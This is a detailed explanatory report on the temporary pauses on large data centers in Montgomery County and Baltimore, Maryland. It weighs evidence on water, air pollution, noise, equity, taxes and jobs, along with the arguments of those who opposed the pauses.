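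Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, in which pumps circulate the same water past the servers and lose almost none of it. But the loop only carries heat out of the building, so the site's total water use also depends on how it releases that heat outdoors. If it uses fans, it needs little water, but if it uses a cooling tower, it can still evaporate a great deal. A council needs to ask which method the developer plans to use.

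Cooling a data center with less water usually takes more electricity. Refrigeration draws the most power on hot afternoons, when demand on the grid also peaks. Generating that power can also use water, since many power plants need it. The increase in electricity use can be small with newer equipment. Microsoft said in December 2024 that its new designs would evaporate no water for cooling and use slightly more energy over a year.

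About 40 percent of data centers in the Potomac basin use only air for cooling, according to *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026), by the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB). Many others use cold outside air in winter and water in summer. Congress created the ICPRB in 1940 to help the states along the river manage it.

The Montgomery County Planning Board's *Climate Assessment for ZTA 26-01* (2026) rated the effect on water quantity a "major negative" because data centers typically use large amounts of water for cooling. That rating was too sweeping, because many sites with cooling towers use that much but air-cooled sites don't. The board did note that each project's design, not zoning, determines the cooling system.

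ICPRB estimates that data centers in the basin use an average of 800 gallons of water a day per megawatt of power demand. Individual sites range from 100 to 1,600 gallons per megawatt, and one with evaporative cooling can need 8,500 on its peak day. Dickerson's planned average is about 190. At the basin average, a 10-megawatt data center would use 8,000 gallons a day, about as much as 27 households using 300 gallons each. On a very hot day, a data center of that size with evaporative cooling could use as much water as 280 households.

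### How much of the Potomac's water is at stake

Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river or a pipe. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. ICPRB assumes that data centers consume 75% of the water they withdraw, so a data center that withdraws 100 gallons would consume 75 and send 25 to a sewage plant.

Where a data center consumes water also matters. If it is upstream of the region's drinking-water intakes, whatever it evaporates never reaches them. ICPRB's estimates separate the two areas:

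| Data center water use, in millions of gallons a day | 2025 average | 2025 peak day | 2050 average | 2050 peak day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington area | 4 | 15 | 22 | over 80 |
| Upstream of the intakes | less than 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 | 17 |

ICPRB describes the 4 million gallons as consumption, but its other figures suggest this may be nearer to total withdrawals. The basin's data centers have a power demand of about 5,400 megawatts. At 800 gallons per megawatt per day, they would withdraw 4.3 million gallons a day and consume 3.2 million.

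Either figure is small compared with the 465 million gallons that the Washington area uses on an average day, according to ICPRB's (2025) summary of its latest water supply study. The region may need 538 million gallons a day by 2050, and data centers' 22 million would be about 4 percent of that.

The summer peak is more worrying because data centers need the most water in hot weather, when people are watering lawns and the river is low. They already account for up to 12 percent of the Washington area's water consumption in summer, though only 1 percent of its withdrawals.

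ICPRB's data show that data centers' demand for cooling water rises when water is scarce. In a drought, that is worse than the "fixed, inflexible baseline draw" described in *The People's Report* (2026), the NAACP's critique of data center plans in Prince George's County, Maryland. *The People's Report* also warns that one large facility may use 5 million gallons a day. That would be more than all the data centers in the Washington area now use on an average day, so it is a poor estimate for a typical project there.

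The region will have plenty of water in most years. ICPRB puts the chance of a shortage at no more than 1 percent in 2030 and 5 percent in 2050. But a drought as severe as the one in 1930 would probably cause serious shortages in 2050 unless the region adds supplies, and data centers would make such a drought harder to get through. Climate change is a larger uncertainty than data centers. ICPRB expects data centers to account for about 7 million of the 147 million gallons that upstream users will consume on an average summer day in 2050, while climate change could cut the river's flow in an extreme drought by as much as 32 percent, or raise it by 9 percent.

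The 2050 estimates also depend on how many data centers open and how they cool their servers. In Northern Virginia, data centers' water use rose by about 86 percent between 2019 and 2023, and a few facilities accounted for much of it, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. ICPRB based its forecast on PJM's projections of electricity demand, and utilities have recently been lowering their own demand projections. ICPRB wants data centers to report their daily water use because an annual average doesn't show the summer peak.

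Cooling with treated wastewater would leave more drinking water for households but not necessarily more water in the river, because a treatment plant would otherwise have returned that wastewater to it. ICPRB therefore suggests putting data centers near sources of treated wastewater downstream of the intakes. Dickerson is upstream of the intakes, and on its hottest days it could consume about as much water as all existing upstream data centers do at their peak, though that is still a very small share of the river's flow.

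None of these estimates apply to Baltimore, which gets most of its water from reservoirs north and west of the city. The city's study will have to cover its own reservoirs, pipes and sewers, and could also cover what data centers put into the sewers. Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026) reported that Virginia does not require anyone to test data centers' wastewater for PFAS, long-lasting chemicals linked to health problems.

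### When the diesel generators run

A data center that gets its power from the grid pollutes the local air mainly through the diesel generators that take over when the power fails. The generators emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and fine particles, which worsen heart and lung disease.

A large campus needs a lot of generators. In March 2026, Maryland approved 92 for an Amazon campus in Frederick, totaling 253 megawatts. Each will have a catalytic system to reduce nitrogen oxides and a filter to catch particles, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application Submitted by Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2026). Aligned Data Centers applied for 168 slightly larger generators at its own Frederick campus.

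Data centers usually get permits as minor sources of pollution. Their generators could emit enough to count as a major source, which would bring much stricter rules, so the company accepts a binding limit on tons of pollution, hours of operation or gallons of fuel. Susan Barnes (2025), a consultant who obtains permits for data centers in Virginia and Maryland, explained this system to Pennsylvania regulators in *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*.

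Federal rules do not limit how long emergency generators can run during a power failure. They allow up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and up to 50 hours for some other uses. Inside Climate News' *Off the Books* gives the example of demand response, in which customers cut their use of grid power when supply is tight. But according to Barnes's slides, the 50 hours do not cover non-emergency demand response or selling power to the grid.

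Estimates of how long the generators run vary widely. Barnes says each one is tested for about 10 hours a year. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) uses 50 to 150 hours. Barnes works for the industry but has years of experience with these permits, and the Texas range goes beyond what federal rules allow for testing.

The difference changes the pollution estimate tenfold. According to the Texas assessment, ten 2.5-megawatt generators running for 100 hours would emit 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. Amazon's 92 generators would produce about as much electricity in 10 hours, so without pollution controls they would emit about 12 metric tons if they ran for 10 hours a year and about 120 if they ran for 100.

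Catalytic equipment can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from generator exhaust, but it has to be hot to work. Many tests last less than 30 minutes, so the equipment may remove little for much of that time. A council could ask for emissions figures for short tests as well as for full load.

### What Virginia's records show

Northern Virginia provides the best evidence of what happens when many data centers are close together. Pitt, Suen and Plisko (2026), in *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia*, mapped state emissions records for 138 of them. From 2015 to 2023, their nitrogen oxide emissions rose by 111 percent and their particle emissions by 139 percent. The VCU Wilder School, where two of the researchers teach, published these shares of pollution from the region's power plants and other stationary sources:

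| Pollutant | Data centers' share now | Share if all emitted the maximum their permits allow |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 11% | 74% |
| Carbon monoxide | 3% | 49% |
| Fine and other particles | 3% | 50% |

The data centers emitted only 4 to 7 percent of what their permits allow. The school also wrote that most data centers run their generators about 5 percent of the time, which would be 438 hours a year, far more than even the Texas estimate. The writer may have confused running time with the share of permitted emissions.

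Pitt and colleagues found that a single data center has only a minor effect, but that some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers already get at least as much pollution from them as others get from the Possum Point power station. Cars and trucks emit far more than either the data centers or the power station.

In the table, actual emissions are the better measure of current harm, while permit limits show what a company could legally emit in a bad year. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2026) criticized a health study of the Vantage data center in Loudoun County for using the maximum permitted emissions, which it said appeared to overstate the real ones. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which commissioned the study, answered that the study and the department's report addressed different questions.

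Years with high generator emissions may become more common. In January, the federal Department of Energy allowed a grid operator to ask data centers to run their generators during a winter storm. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* reported that Virginia regulators have also considered broadening the definition of an emergency. Some data centers already emit 30 percent or more of their limit.

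The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Axios that generators run rarely and cited a 2024 state study that called them a "relatively small contributor to regional air pollution." The Virginia figures mostly support the study's description for the region, but people living next to a cluster can have much higher exposure than the regional average.

The industry's other answer is cleaner equipment, which would help. Since July 1, Virginia has required data centers seeking new air permits to use generators that are cleaner than many existing ones. The original version of ZTA 26-01 would have required data center generators in Montgomery County to meet the federal Tier 4 standard or its equivalent. Berbert and colleagues supported this because Tier 4 engines emit over 90 percent less nitrogen oxides and particles than Tier 1 engines from the 1990s. Federal rules still allow Tier 2 engines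 for emergency generators, so Tier 2 is a fairer comparison, and the improvement over it is smaller but still large.

Cleaner engines can also run longer before they reach a permit's limit on tons emitted, as Barnes noted. A county that wants to limit noise or the number of test days, as well as total pollution, also needs a limit on operating hours.

Pitt and colleagues worked from emissions records, so they did not measure what people near the data centers breathe. Virginia has begun an air-monitoring project in its "data center alley" that could help provide those measurements.

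### Pollution from distant power plants

The Montgomery County Planning Board expected data centers to cause a major increase in greenhouse gas emissions from the power plants that supply their electricity and a minor increase from their backup generators. It rated their effect on local air quality as indeterminate.

Refusing a building permit can prevent a data center's exhaust but, as with Dickerson's carbon emissions, does little about pollution from power plants. Baltimore residents can breathe pollution from nearby plants that run longer to serve data centers in Virginia, and the city's moratorium doesn't protect them from it.

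### How loud is a data center?

Cooling fans and chillers hum day and night. Generators are louder but run much less often. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, found in 2024 that data center noise was generally not loud enough to damage hearing, but that the constant sound disturbed some nearby residents.

Montgomery County's noise law limits sound at homes to 65 decibels during the day and 55 at night. An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. In open air, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data center's cooling equipment measured 75 decibels at 50 feet, the sound would fall like this:

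| Distance | Approximate level |
|---|---|
| 50 feet | 75 decibels |
| 250 feet | 61 decibels |
| 500 feet | 55 decibels |
| 2,500 feet | 41 decibels |

In this example, the extra 500-foot setback in the first version of ZTA 26-01 would be just enough to meet the nighttime noise limit. The nearest home to the Dickerson campus would be about 2,500 feet away. Sound from equipment spread across a long roof fades more slowly at first, but walls and hills can block some of it.

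A common enclosure limits the noise from one generator to about 75 decibels at 23 feet, or 48 at 500 feet. Ten generators running together would produce about 58 decibels at 500 feet, which is over the nighttime limit. An operator can avoid exceeding the limit in tests by running them one at a time during the day, but not when the power fails.

The evidence on noise is weaker than the evidence on water or air because most published figures are engineers' predictions for particular projects. Ordinary decibel readings give little weight to low-pitched sound, so a building can meet the limit and still produce a hum that keeps people awake. A site that saves water by cooling with air usually needs more fans, which can add noise.

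Montgomery's first zoning draft would have required a noise study and required data centers to meet the noise limit at the property line, as measured with a sound meter. Berbert and colleagues advised moving the meter requirement from the zoning text to the conditions of approval, because nobody can take a reading before construction. That would work only if the county took the readings and made the owner fix any violation.

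### Would Black neighborhoods bear most of the harm?

Cohen blamed redlining, racial housing covenants and disinvestment for the worse air and higher asthma rates in Baltimore's majority-Black neighborhoods. New pollution there would reach people who are already less healthy. He cited the NAACP and the University of Alabama at Birmingham for his claim that data centers tend to go to such neighborhoods. Pryce did not identify the university's study.

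The NAACP said its report had influenced Mayor Scott, but the report covers Prince George's County, not Baltimore. The NAACP wrote it with the Center for Engagement, Environmental Justice, and Health in response to a county task force. The report examines a data center proposed for the former Landover Mall, in a community that is about 67 percent Black. Landover scores 0.86 out of 1 on a federal index that combines pollution, poverty and poor health.

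That score is good evidence that Landover already has more than its share of problems, but it can't show what a data center would add, because nobody has built one on the site. The NAACP also argues that pollution from Loudoun County's data centers drifts into Prince George's, but the monitor reading it cites for Loudoun includes fine particles from every source. The reading was 7.3 micrograms per cubic meter, below the federal limit of 9, even though Loudoun has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

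A national study, Hampton and Nost's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (2025), has a similar limitation. It examined the areas within a mile of 550 data centers, home to about 4 million people, and found that people of color there tended to live with worse air than white people did. Hampton and Nost note that they counted pollution from all sources, including traffic. The result therefore supports Cohen's point that data centers are often near people who already breathe bad air, but it does not show that the data centers caused the pollution.

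Pitt and colleagues came closer to testing the claim because they mapped emissions from data centers alone. In Northern Virginia, higher exposure was associated with lower incomes and less education, "but notably not race." The pattern could differ in Baltimore, where poorer neighborhoods are much more likely to be majority-Black. Westport and Cherry Hill, for example, are majority-Black neighborhoods across the water from Baltimore Peninsula, the most likely site for a large data center before the moratorium.

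In research for Time magazine, University of Tennessee researchers found that peak nitrogen dioxide rose by 79 percent near Elon Musk's xAI data center in Memphis and by 9 percent in Boxtown, a nearby Black neighborhood, according to Word In Black (2025). But xAI was powering the site with gas turbines, and the Environmental Protection Agency later found that it had used 35 of them illegally, as Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* reported. A data center that uses grid power and tests diesel generators for a few hours a year would pollute far less, so the Memphis measurements are a poor basis for predicting the effects of an ordinary data center. They are still a good reason for Baltimore to restrict on-site power plants.

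Developers often answer concerns about neighborhoods by proposing to reuse industrial land. This makes sense at Dickerson, where Atmosphere would replace a coal plant far from most homes. It is less reassuring in Baltimore, where industrial land often adjoins the neighborhoods Cohen wanted to protect. Old industrial sites may also have contaminated soil, though the Maryland Department of the Environment can impose extra rules to keep construction from spreading the contamination. The Montgomery planning board warned that data centers could make industrial areas hotter by adding large buildings, pavement and equipment that gives off heat.

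### Montgomery County's racial equity review

The Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight's *Racial Equity and Social Justice (RESJ) Impact Statement* (2026) for ZTA 26-01 offered no analysis, reached no conclusion and recommended no changes, although county law calls for a racial equity review of zoning amendments. The office said it would address the subject in a longer report on data centers that the council had requested. It is unconfirmed whether that report is finished.

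The review is dated January 27, a week after the council introduced the amendment and before the July decision to turn ZTA 26-01 into a ban on the largest data centers. In February, the same office reviewed Glass's task force bill and could not determine how it would affect racial equity, mainly because nobody knew who would serve on the task force or what it would recommend.

The amendment's first version included a fairness test. A developer would have had to show that its site would not disproportionately harm "overburdened" or "underserved" communities, as state law defines them. Berbert and colleagues found that all but two of the county's census tracts met at least one definition. The test would have helped a hearing examiner little in deciding which neighborhoods most need protection, so the planners recommended using the county's own equity index, which identifies the most disadvantaged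 tracts.

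## What do opponents of the pauses say about jobs, taxes and delay?

Opponents of the Montgomery County bills argued that a pause would drive away investors, tax revenue and construction work. They are right that a large data center can pay a county much more in taxes than it costs in services. Their claims about permanent jobs are weaker, because a data center needs few workers once it opens. Their alternative of finishing the zoning rules without stopping permits was reasonable, but it depended on the council acting quickly. In Baltimore City, hardly anyone opposed the pause in public. No developer is reported to have left either place because of a pause.

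### The testimony against the Montgomery bills

The opponents were few but well organized. About 30 people spoke at the council's February hearing on data center rules and 218 sent written testimony, many of them asking for a moratorium, according to Bisnow's *Next Door To Data Center Alley*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, published the sharpest criticism of the 18-month pause. Its *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) acknowledges that few of the written submissions opposed the pause.

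The Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce made the broadest economic case. Its president, Franco (2026), told the council that data centers bring "significant and stable tax revenues" and demand little from public services. She said a pause would put the Dickerson project at risk and deter companies in fields that depend on computing, such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Instead, she wanted the council to pass ZTA 26-01, which at the time would have allowed data centers in industrial zones.

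The Realtors' association, GCAAR, also preferred ZTA 26-01. It called moratoriums a last resort and said that canceling projects already under way was "not good faith governance." It compared the bills to a former county policy that stopped new housing in areas with overcrowded schools, and said that policy had worsened the housing shortage. The council unanimously repealed the policy in 2020.

The comparison doesn't fit the permit pause well, since the pause ends automatically in early 2028. It better fits the zoning ban on the largest data centers, which has no end date, but the council's leaders proposed that ban a month after the Realtors testified.

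Esther Wells, the Republican candidate for county executive, said the bills would signal to the market that the county was "closed for business." She also accused the county of defying state policy (Wells 2026, *Strong Opposition to Expedited Bills 19-26 and 24-26*). She cited the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act of 2024, which she said all 35 of the county's state legislators had supported.

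That act exempted data centers' backup generators from a long review by the Public Service Commission. It did not require counties to allow data centers, so a local pause doesn't violate it. State policy was also less one-sided than Wells suggested. The Banner reported that in 2025 the legislature overrode Governor Moore's veto of a bill ordering a study of data centers' effects.

Wells made a better argument when she pointed out that neither bill clearly exempted small data centers that serve hospitals and research institutions. The final law largely solved this by applying only to data centers of 25 megawatts or more. She also worried about federal agencies such as the National Institutes of Health, but a county generally cannot stop the federal government from building on federal land.

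Krinsky (2026), a resident, argued that a pause would be unfair because it would push data centers into "poorer and less politically connected areas" while doing little about electricity costs, which the whole region shares. He is right about the shared costs. But some of the less wealthy places nearby, including Prince George's County, have also adopted pauses, so a developer turned away from Montgomery could not simply move there.

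### Could the council have written rules without a freeze?

The chamber, the Realtors and the Maryland Tech Council (2026), the state's largest technology trade group, supported ZTA 26-01 in its original form. They argued that companies can plan around strict rules but not around a halt. Atmosphere also accepted most of the proposed rules.

This could have worked, because Atmosphere still needed several approvals before it could get a building permit. If the council had passed the zoning amendment by early fall, the new rules would probably have applied to Dickerson without any pause.

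But the council had already spent six months on the amendment, partly because it stopped to work on the budget. More delay might have let Atmosphere start building under the old rules. The pause removed that risk, along with a deadline that might have made the council work faster.

The council then turned the opponents' preferred measure into a ban on the largest data centers, making it the stricter of the two. ITIF asked why the council had restricted large data centers before completing the analysis it said it needed. The sponsors answered that the prohibition is temporary. Still, the council now has to vote before anyone can build a large data center, whereas under the rules the chamber supported, a developer would have needed only to meet the conditions.

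### How much tax revenue is at stake?

The opponents' best evidence comes from Loudoun County, Virginia. Data centers supply 45 percent of its local taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). They pay nearly $1.3 billion a year, judging by the size of a county reserve fund that holds slightly more than a tenth of their annual taxes.

Kelly Schulz, the Maryland Tech Council's chief executive, told the Montgomery council in February that Loudoun collects $26 from data centers for every $1 it spends on services for them, a figure that comes from Loudoun's government, The Banner reported. A high ratio is believable because data centers have few workers and no residents, so they add little to school costs, usually a county's largest expense. But the ratio covers only county services, so it leaves out problems such as noise and higher electricity bills.

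Montgomery would collect less than Loudoun from the same data center because it taxes equipment at a lower rate. MuniCap (2023), a public finance consulting firm, listed rates of $4.20 per $100 of value in Loudoun and $1.74 in Montgomery. Loudoun has since cut its rate to $4.15. If all the revenue came from equipment, and services cost the same in both counties, Loudoun's $26 would be about $11 in Montgomery, which is still a very good return.

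Loudoun's experience gives less support to Franco's claim that the revenue is stable. The county created its reserve fund in 2023 because of the risk of depending on data centers, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Servers lose taxable value as they age, so a county's revenue can fall if owners stop replacing them.

Most of the large figures in Maryland are forecasts. Frederick County has the state's biggest data center campus, which is under construction at a former aluminum smelter. A 2023 study for the Maryland Tech Council predicted that the campus would pay the county $41 million a year, Conduit Street (2023) reported. Its current developer, Catellus, now predicts about $215 million a year in taxes and fees, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). The newer forecast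 is about five times the older one, which is a reason to be careful with both.

Frederick County Executive Jessica Fitzwater told the Maryland General Assembly that the campus had generated more than $50 million in recordation tax by November 2025. The county charges that tax when someone records a deed or mortgage, so it doesn't come in every year as property tax does.

Howard County collects much less. Its *Council Bill 31-2026 Fiscal Analysis* (2026) reports $552,176 in revenue from "data processing centers" in tax year 2025, up from $507,619 in 2023. The analysis lists only one of Howard's several sites, though the Banner described the figure as the county's revenue from data centers in general. The figure is a poor guide to what a 360-megawatt campus would pay, but it shows that an ordinary data center won't transform a county's budget.

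| Project | County revenue per year | Permanent jobs | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick campus, 2023 | $41 million | 1,700 | Forecast for the Maryland Tech Council |
| Frederick campus, 2026 | $215 million | 9,800 | Developer's forecast |
| Dickerson campus | about $51 million | about 250 | Developer's forecast |
| Howard County site | $552,176 | Not given | Actual revenue, 2025 |

The Dickerson figure comes from Atmosphere's estimate, cited by ITIF, that its $1.4 billion project would pay the county $758 million over 15 years, or about $51 million a year. At a tax rate of $1.74 per $100, collecting that much would require at least $2.9 billion of taxable property, about twice the project's stated cost. The estimate therefore probably includes servers that future tenants would install, or other taxes such as the county's tax on energy use. Either way, the estimate depends on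 companies filling the buildings.

Bisnow reported that Montgomery County expects to lose $854 million in tax revenue over six years because of federal job cuts and falling commercial property values. That averages $142 million a year, and taxes from the Dickerson campus could eventually replace about a third of it. They would replace much less within those six years because Atmosphere would first have to build the campus.

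Montgomery County's budget office concluded that the moratorium would "not affect County revenues or expenditures." ITIF reasonably objected that lost revenue is a cost even if it never appears in a budget. Howard County's analysts were more accurate when they wrote that their pause "may defer" revenue. If Atmosphere opened Dickerson 18 months late, Montgomery would wait that long for about $76 million. If the company abandoned the project and nobody replaced it, the county would lose the full $758 million.

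Supporters of the pause replied that the county needs to know how much revenue it would keep after its own costs. Gannon (2026), in *Testimony of the Montgomery County Civic Federation*, asked for an estimate that subtracts tax incentives, emergency services, environmental monitoring and other public spending. Neither the chamber nor ITIF provided one. Loudoun's ratio suggests the county budget would benefit, but it does not reflect the costs of a project with unusual needs, such as the specialized firefighting equipment Gannon thought Dickerson's batteries might require.

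### What does the sales tax exemption cost?

The state can lose money on a data center even when the county gains. Maryland charges a 6 percent sales tax, but since 2020 it has exempted equipment for data centers that invest at least $5 million ($2 million in some areas) and create five jobs within three years. The exemption lasts 10 years, or 20 for a company that invests at least $250 million in its first decade, the Maryland Department of Commerce told the General Assembly.

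Ten data centers have qualified for Maryland's tax exemptions. The Maryland Center on Economic Policy's *Maryland Should End Costly Tax Breaks for Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the exemptions had cost about $22 million in revenue as of 2025, based on data that the group says the state shared on request. But the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) says that neither the Department of Commerce nor the state comptroller has data on the value of the exemptions, so the total is uncertain.

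The cost will grow as companies build larger data centers, because every $1 billion of exempt equipment costs the state $60 million. The Banner cited an estimate from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, that Virginia lost nearly $2 billion in the last fiscal year.

The industry's own figures allow a rough comparison of a data center's tax revenue with the cost of its tax exemption. The Maryland Tech Council (2026) says an 800,000-square-foot data center generates $14 million a year in state taxes. MuniCap assumed $581 of taxable equipment per square foot, or about $465 million for a building that size. Exempting that equipment would cost the state $28 million, or two years of the promised taxes, and the state would lose more each time the owner replaced the servers.

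By that calculation, the state still gains more than it gives up, provided the data center would not have been built without the exemption. Otherwise, the state gave up the $28 million for nothing. The loss would be larger for an AI data center, because AI servers cost much more per square foot than MuniCap assumed.

The proposed statewide moratorium and a bill to repeal the exemption both died in committee in 2026, according to the Maryland Tech Council. Counties can also reduce their own tax on data center equipment. A coalition of climate groups told the Maryland General Assembly that only Anne Arundel, Howard and Prince George's had done so by February. Montgomery was not among them, so its possible gain from Dickerson did not depend on ending a local tax break.

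### How many jobs does a data center create?

Construction unions opposed both Montgomery bills. In *Written Testimony* on behalf of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), Clark (2026) asked council members what else they would do to create private-sector jobs with health benefits and pensions. Lamar Mutts, of the regional carpenters' council, said the work lets people support families and buy homes, WTOP News reported. Their concern was reasonable because, according to ITIF, the county lost more jobs in 2025 than any other in Maryland.

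The Maryland Tech Council says that building an 800,000-square-foot data center supports about 5,000 construction jobs and that such jobs often last five years. Most of the 5,000 can't last that long. If they all did, they would add up to 25,000 years of work, and the project's $775 million in economic activity would cover only $31,000 for each year of work, even before paying for materials. The figure more likely counts one year of work as one job, which would still mean an average of about 1,000 workers over five years.

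Moschella (2026), a county resident, replied that construction jobs are temporary and may not go to people who live in the county. The same is true of most construction jobs. But it does limit how much local workers would lose from a local pause, since Local 26 also represents electricians in Northern Virginia and some of the same people could build a project that moved there. Montgomery would still lose the taxes.

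Estimates of permanent jobs vary widely. The Tech Council gives about 500 for its 800,000-square-foot example. Greenbelt News Review's *What's the Deal with Data Centers?* gives 50 for a 250,000-square-foot building, equivalent to 160 jobs at 800,000 square feet. According to the same article, an average Costco employs 200 to 300 people in 147,000 square feet. The Tech Council counts jobs that a data center "supports," which often include jobs at suppliers and other local businesses.

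The same difference may explain why forecasts for the Frederick campus range from 1,700 jobs in the 2023 study to 9,800 from Catellus and 15,500 statewide from the Department of Commerce. The best available count is much lower, with Maryland data centers that used the sales tax exemption reporting a total of 276 jobs as of 2025, according to the Maryland Center on Economic Policy. Some of those facilities were small or had only recently qualified, so new campuses will employ more. Even so, the 250 jobs Atmosphere expects at Dickerson are few for a $1.4 billion project.

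Because data centers create few permanent jobs, they also generate little income tax. A study of a data center the company Rowan planned on the Frederick campus predicted that it would employ 100 people and bring the county $7 million a year in taxes, according to Center Maryland's *Study says planned Rowan data center would generate $7M in county taxes* (2024). Only $200,000 of that would come from income tax. The financial case for a data center therefore depends almost entirely on property taxes.

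### Opposition in Baltimore County and Baltimore City

In Baltimore County, the Maryland Tech Council, trade organizations and unions asked for a shorter pause, warning in early 2026 that a long one could drive away jobs and tax revenue. Christopher Mudd, a lawyer for a developer, joined them. He told the County Council that his client, which wanted to turn a vacant Social Security building in Woodlawn into a 150-megawatt data center, was close to an agreement with an operator.

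Councilman Izzy Patoka responded with an amendment to end the pause on August 30, about seven months after it began. The amendment failed 5-2, and the council unanimously passed a pause that could last until January 1, 2027.

Baltimore City's bill drew no comparable campaign and little criticism, apart from the development agency's request for a higher threshold, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's remark about Johns Hopkins, and some praise for data centers at the May 6 hearing. News coverage of the bill mentions no chamber of commerce or union that testified against it.

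This is probably because nobody had a large project in the city to lose. The pause could still cost Baltimore tax revenue. The city has the highest property tax rate in Maryland and charges more than $5 per $100 on business equipment, which is above Loudoun's rate for data centers. A data center that received no tax breaks would therefore pay Baltimore much more than it would pay Montgomery County, but nobody appears to have raised this during the debate.

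### Is six months too short, or two years too long?

Supporters argued that six months was too short. Gannon said the county had to review technical studies, write zoning and environmental standards, and work with state and federal regulators on who pays for the grid. A special tax rate for data centers might also need a state law. The legislature meets from January to April, so a six-month pause passed in late July would have ended early in the 2027 session, while an 18-month pause covers the whole session.

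She also argued that residents often learn about projects too late to influence them. The history of Dickerson partly supports this. Only one member of the public testified in 2024. The Sugarloaf association already knew about the idea, but neighbors had no detailed plan and no rules to judge it by. Steven Findlay, of the association, told Barnes that the pause gives residents a chance to work through their questions.

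Other counties' experience also suggests that six months is too short. Prince George's County began with a 180-day pause and adopted a two-year one in July, according to WTOP News' *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026). Bansil (2026) reported in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* that Baltimore County extended its pause by a year in September.

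Opponents can read the same extensions as proof that a council will use whatever time it gives itself. Schulz objected that Baltimore County was considering an extension before it had received its own study, according to WMAR-2 News. Both explanations are plausible, and the extensions alone are not enough to tell which is right.

Howard County has the most detailed timetable. It passed a pause of about 17 months, until November 2, 2027. Its task force has a year to report, which leaves the newly elected council time to finish the spring budget, hold hearings and vote. Montgomery also elected a new council in November, so a similar schedule makes sense there.

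Montgomery's council members said 18 months would give them time to see state and county studies before writing permanent rules, S&P Global reported. Bisnow reported that those studies were due in the fall and winter. If they arrive on schedule, the council will have about a year left, which should be enough to draft and pass a zoning amendment.

The case for a full two years was weaker. Gannon listed a lot of work but did not estimate how long each part would take, and nobody explained what the county could do in 24 months that it couldn't do in 18. In arguing for a short pause, ITIF suggested "several months" and Wells said the county could copy what had worked for its neighbors, but they didn't offer a schedule either.

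Some people disliked delay because they wanted a permanent ban. Prabu Selvam, an emergency room doctor who was running for the county council, told its members to "stop delaying the decision" and allow no new data centers.

### Has any developer left?

Atmosphere has not publicly abandoned Dickerson. Its chief executive, Chuck McBride, told The Banner in June that the company respected the county's wish to take time. But he was responding to the six-month order, so his statement is weak evidence that Atmosphere will wait until 2028. The company also has projects planned in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee.

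Thoms (2026), who supported a moratorium, argued that another developer could take Atmosphere's place. That is plausible because the land, power lines and river intake would still be there. The outcome at Woodlawn is unconfirmed. Mudd's client had not applied for a permit when Baltimore County's pause began.

An earlier case in Frederick County shows that developers sometimes leave and can come back. In 2023, Aligned Data Centers dropped its plans for the Frederick campus after the Public Service Commission refused to exempt all 168 of its backup generators from a full review. The following spring, the legislature passed the streamlining act that Wells cited, and Aligned returned. Aligned had left because of a regulatory decision, not a moratorium, and the state had to change its law to win the company back.

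Catellus stayed in Frederick County and accepted tougher terms in a September agreement with the county, including $110 million in community benefits and about 3.3 million fewer square feet of buildings. But three sites on the campus were already under construction, so leaving would have been expensive. Atmosphere has built nothing at Dickerson, so it could leave more easily.

The broader claim that a pause discourages companies that have not yet applied is harder to test, because nobody can count those companies. Tom Ballentine of NAIOP Maryland, a commercial real estate group, warned Howard County of "a negative market signal that may not be easily reversed." But because so many Maryland counties are pausing at once, the signal reflects on the state more than on Montgomery or Baltimore.

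Virginia has also become more expensive for data centers. It kept their sales tax exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on their electricity, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). A 360-megawatt campus running at full power all year would owe about $35 million.

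## What rules could replace the pauses?

Neither council has agreed on permanent rules. Baltimore's main proposal, Council Bill 26-0174, would require the City Council to vote on each data center, but the Planning Commission declined to support it and many residents want a permanent ban instead. Montgomery County worked for six months on detailed standards for industrial zones, then dropped them in July for a temporary prohibition. Large data centers will become legal again in Baltimore if the city misses its deadline, but they will stay prohibited in Montgomery County if the county misses its own.

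### Porter's bill in Baltimore

Councilmember Phylicia Porter's bill would require Baltimore's council to pass an ordinance for each data center project, which the mayor could sign or veto. The city's zoning code already requires this for some conditional uses, but the Board of Municipal and Zoning Appeals decides most of them after a hearing. The bill would also require public input and a health equity assessment, which normally examines how a project would affect people's health and whether the harm would fall on those who are already worse off.

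Porter defended the bill at a crowded Planning Commission meeting on August 27, according to WMAR's *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City as neighbors oppose legislation*. She wanted rules in place before the moratorium ended and worried that the federal government might challenge it sooner. "The moratorium is not public policy," she said, and the city was "fully unprotected at this point."

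That was an exaggeration, because the moratorium is a law that prohibits data centers of 10 megawatts or more. But it does not cover smaller ones, and nothing will replace it automatically when it ends. If a court struck it down early, the city would also return to zoning rules that did not ban data centers, so a second law would be useful. Whether the federal government has grounds for a challenge is a separate question, and the commissioners did not share her concern.

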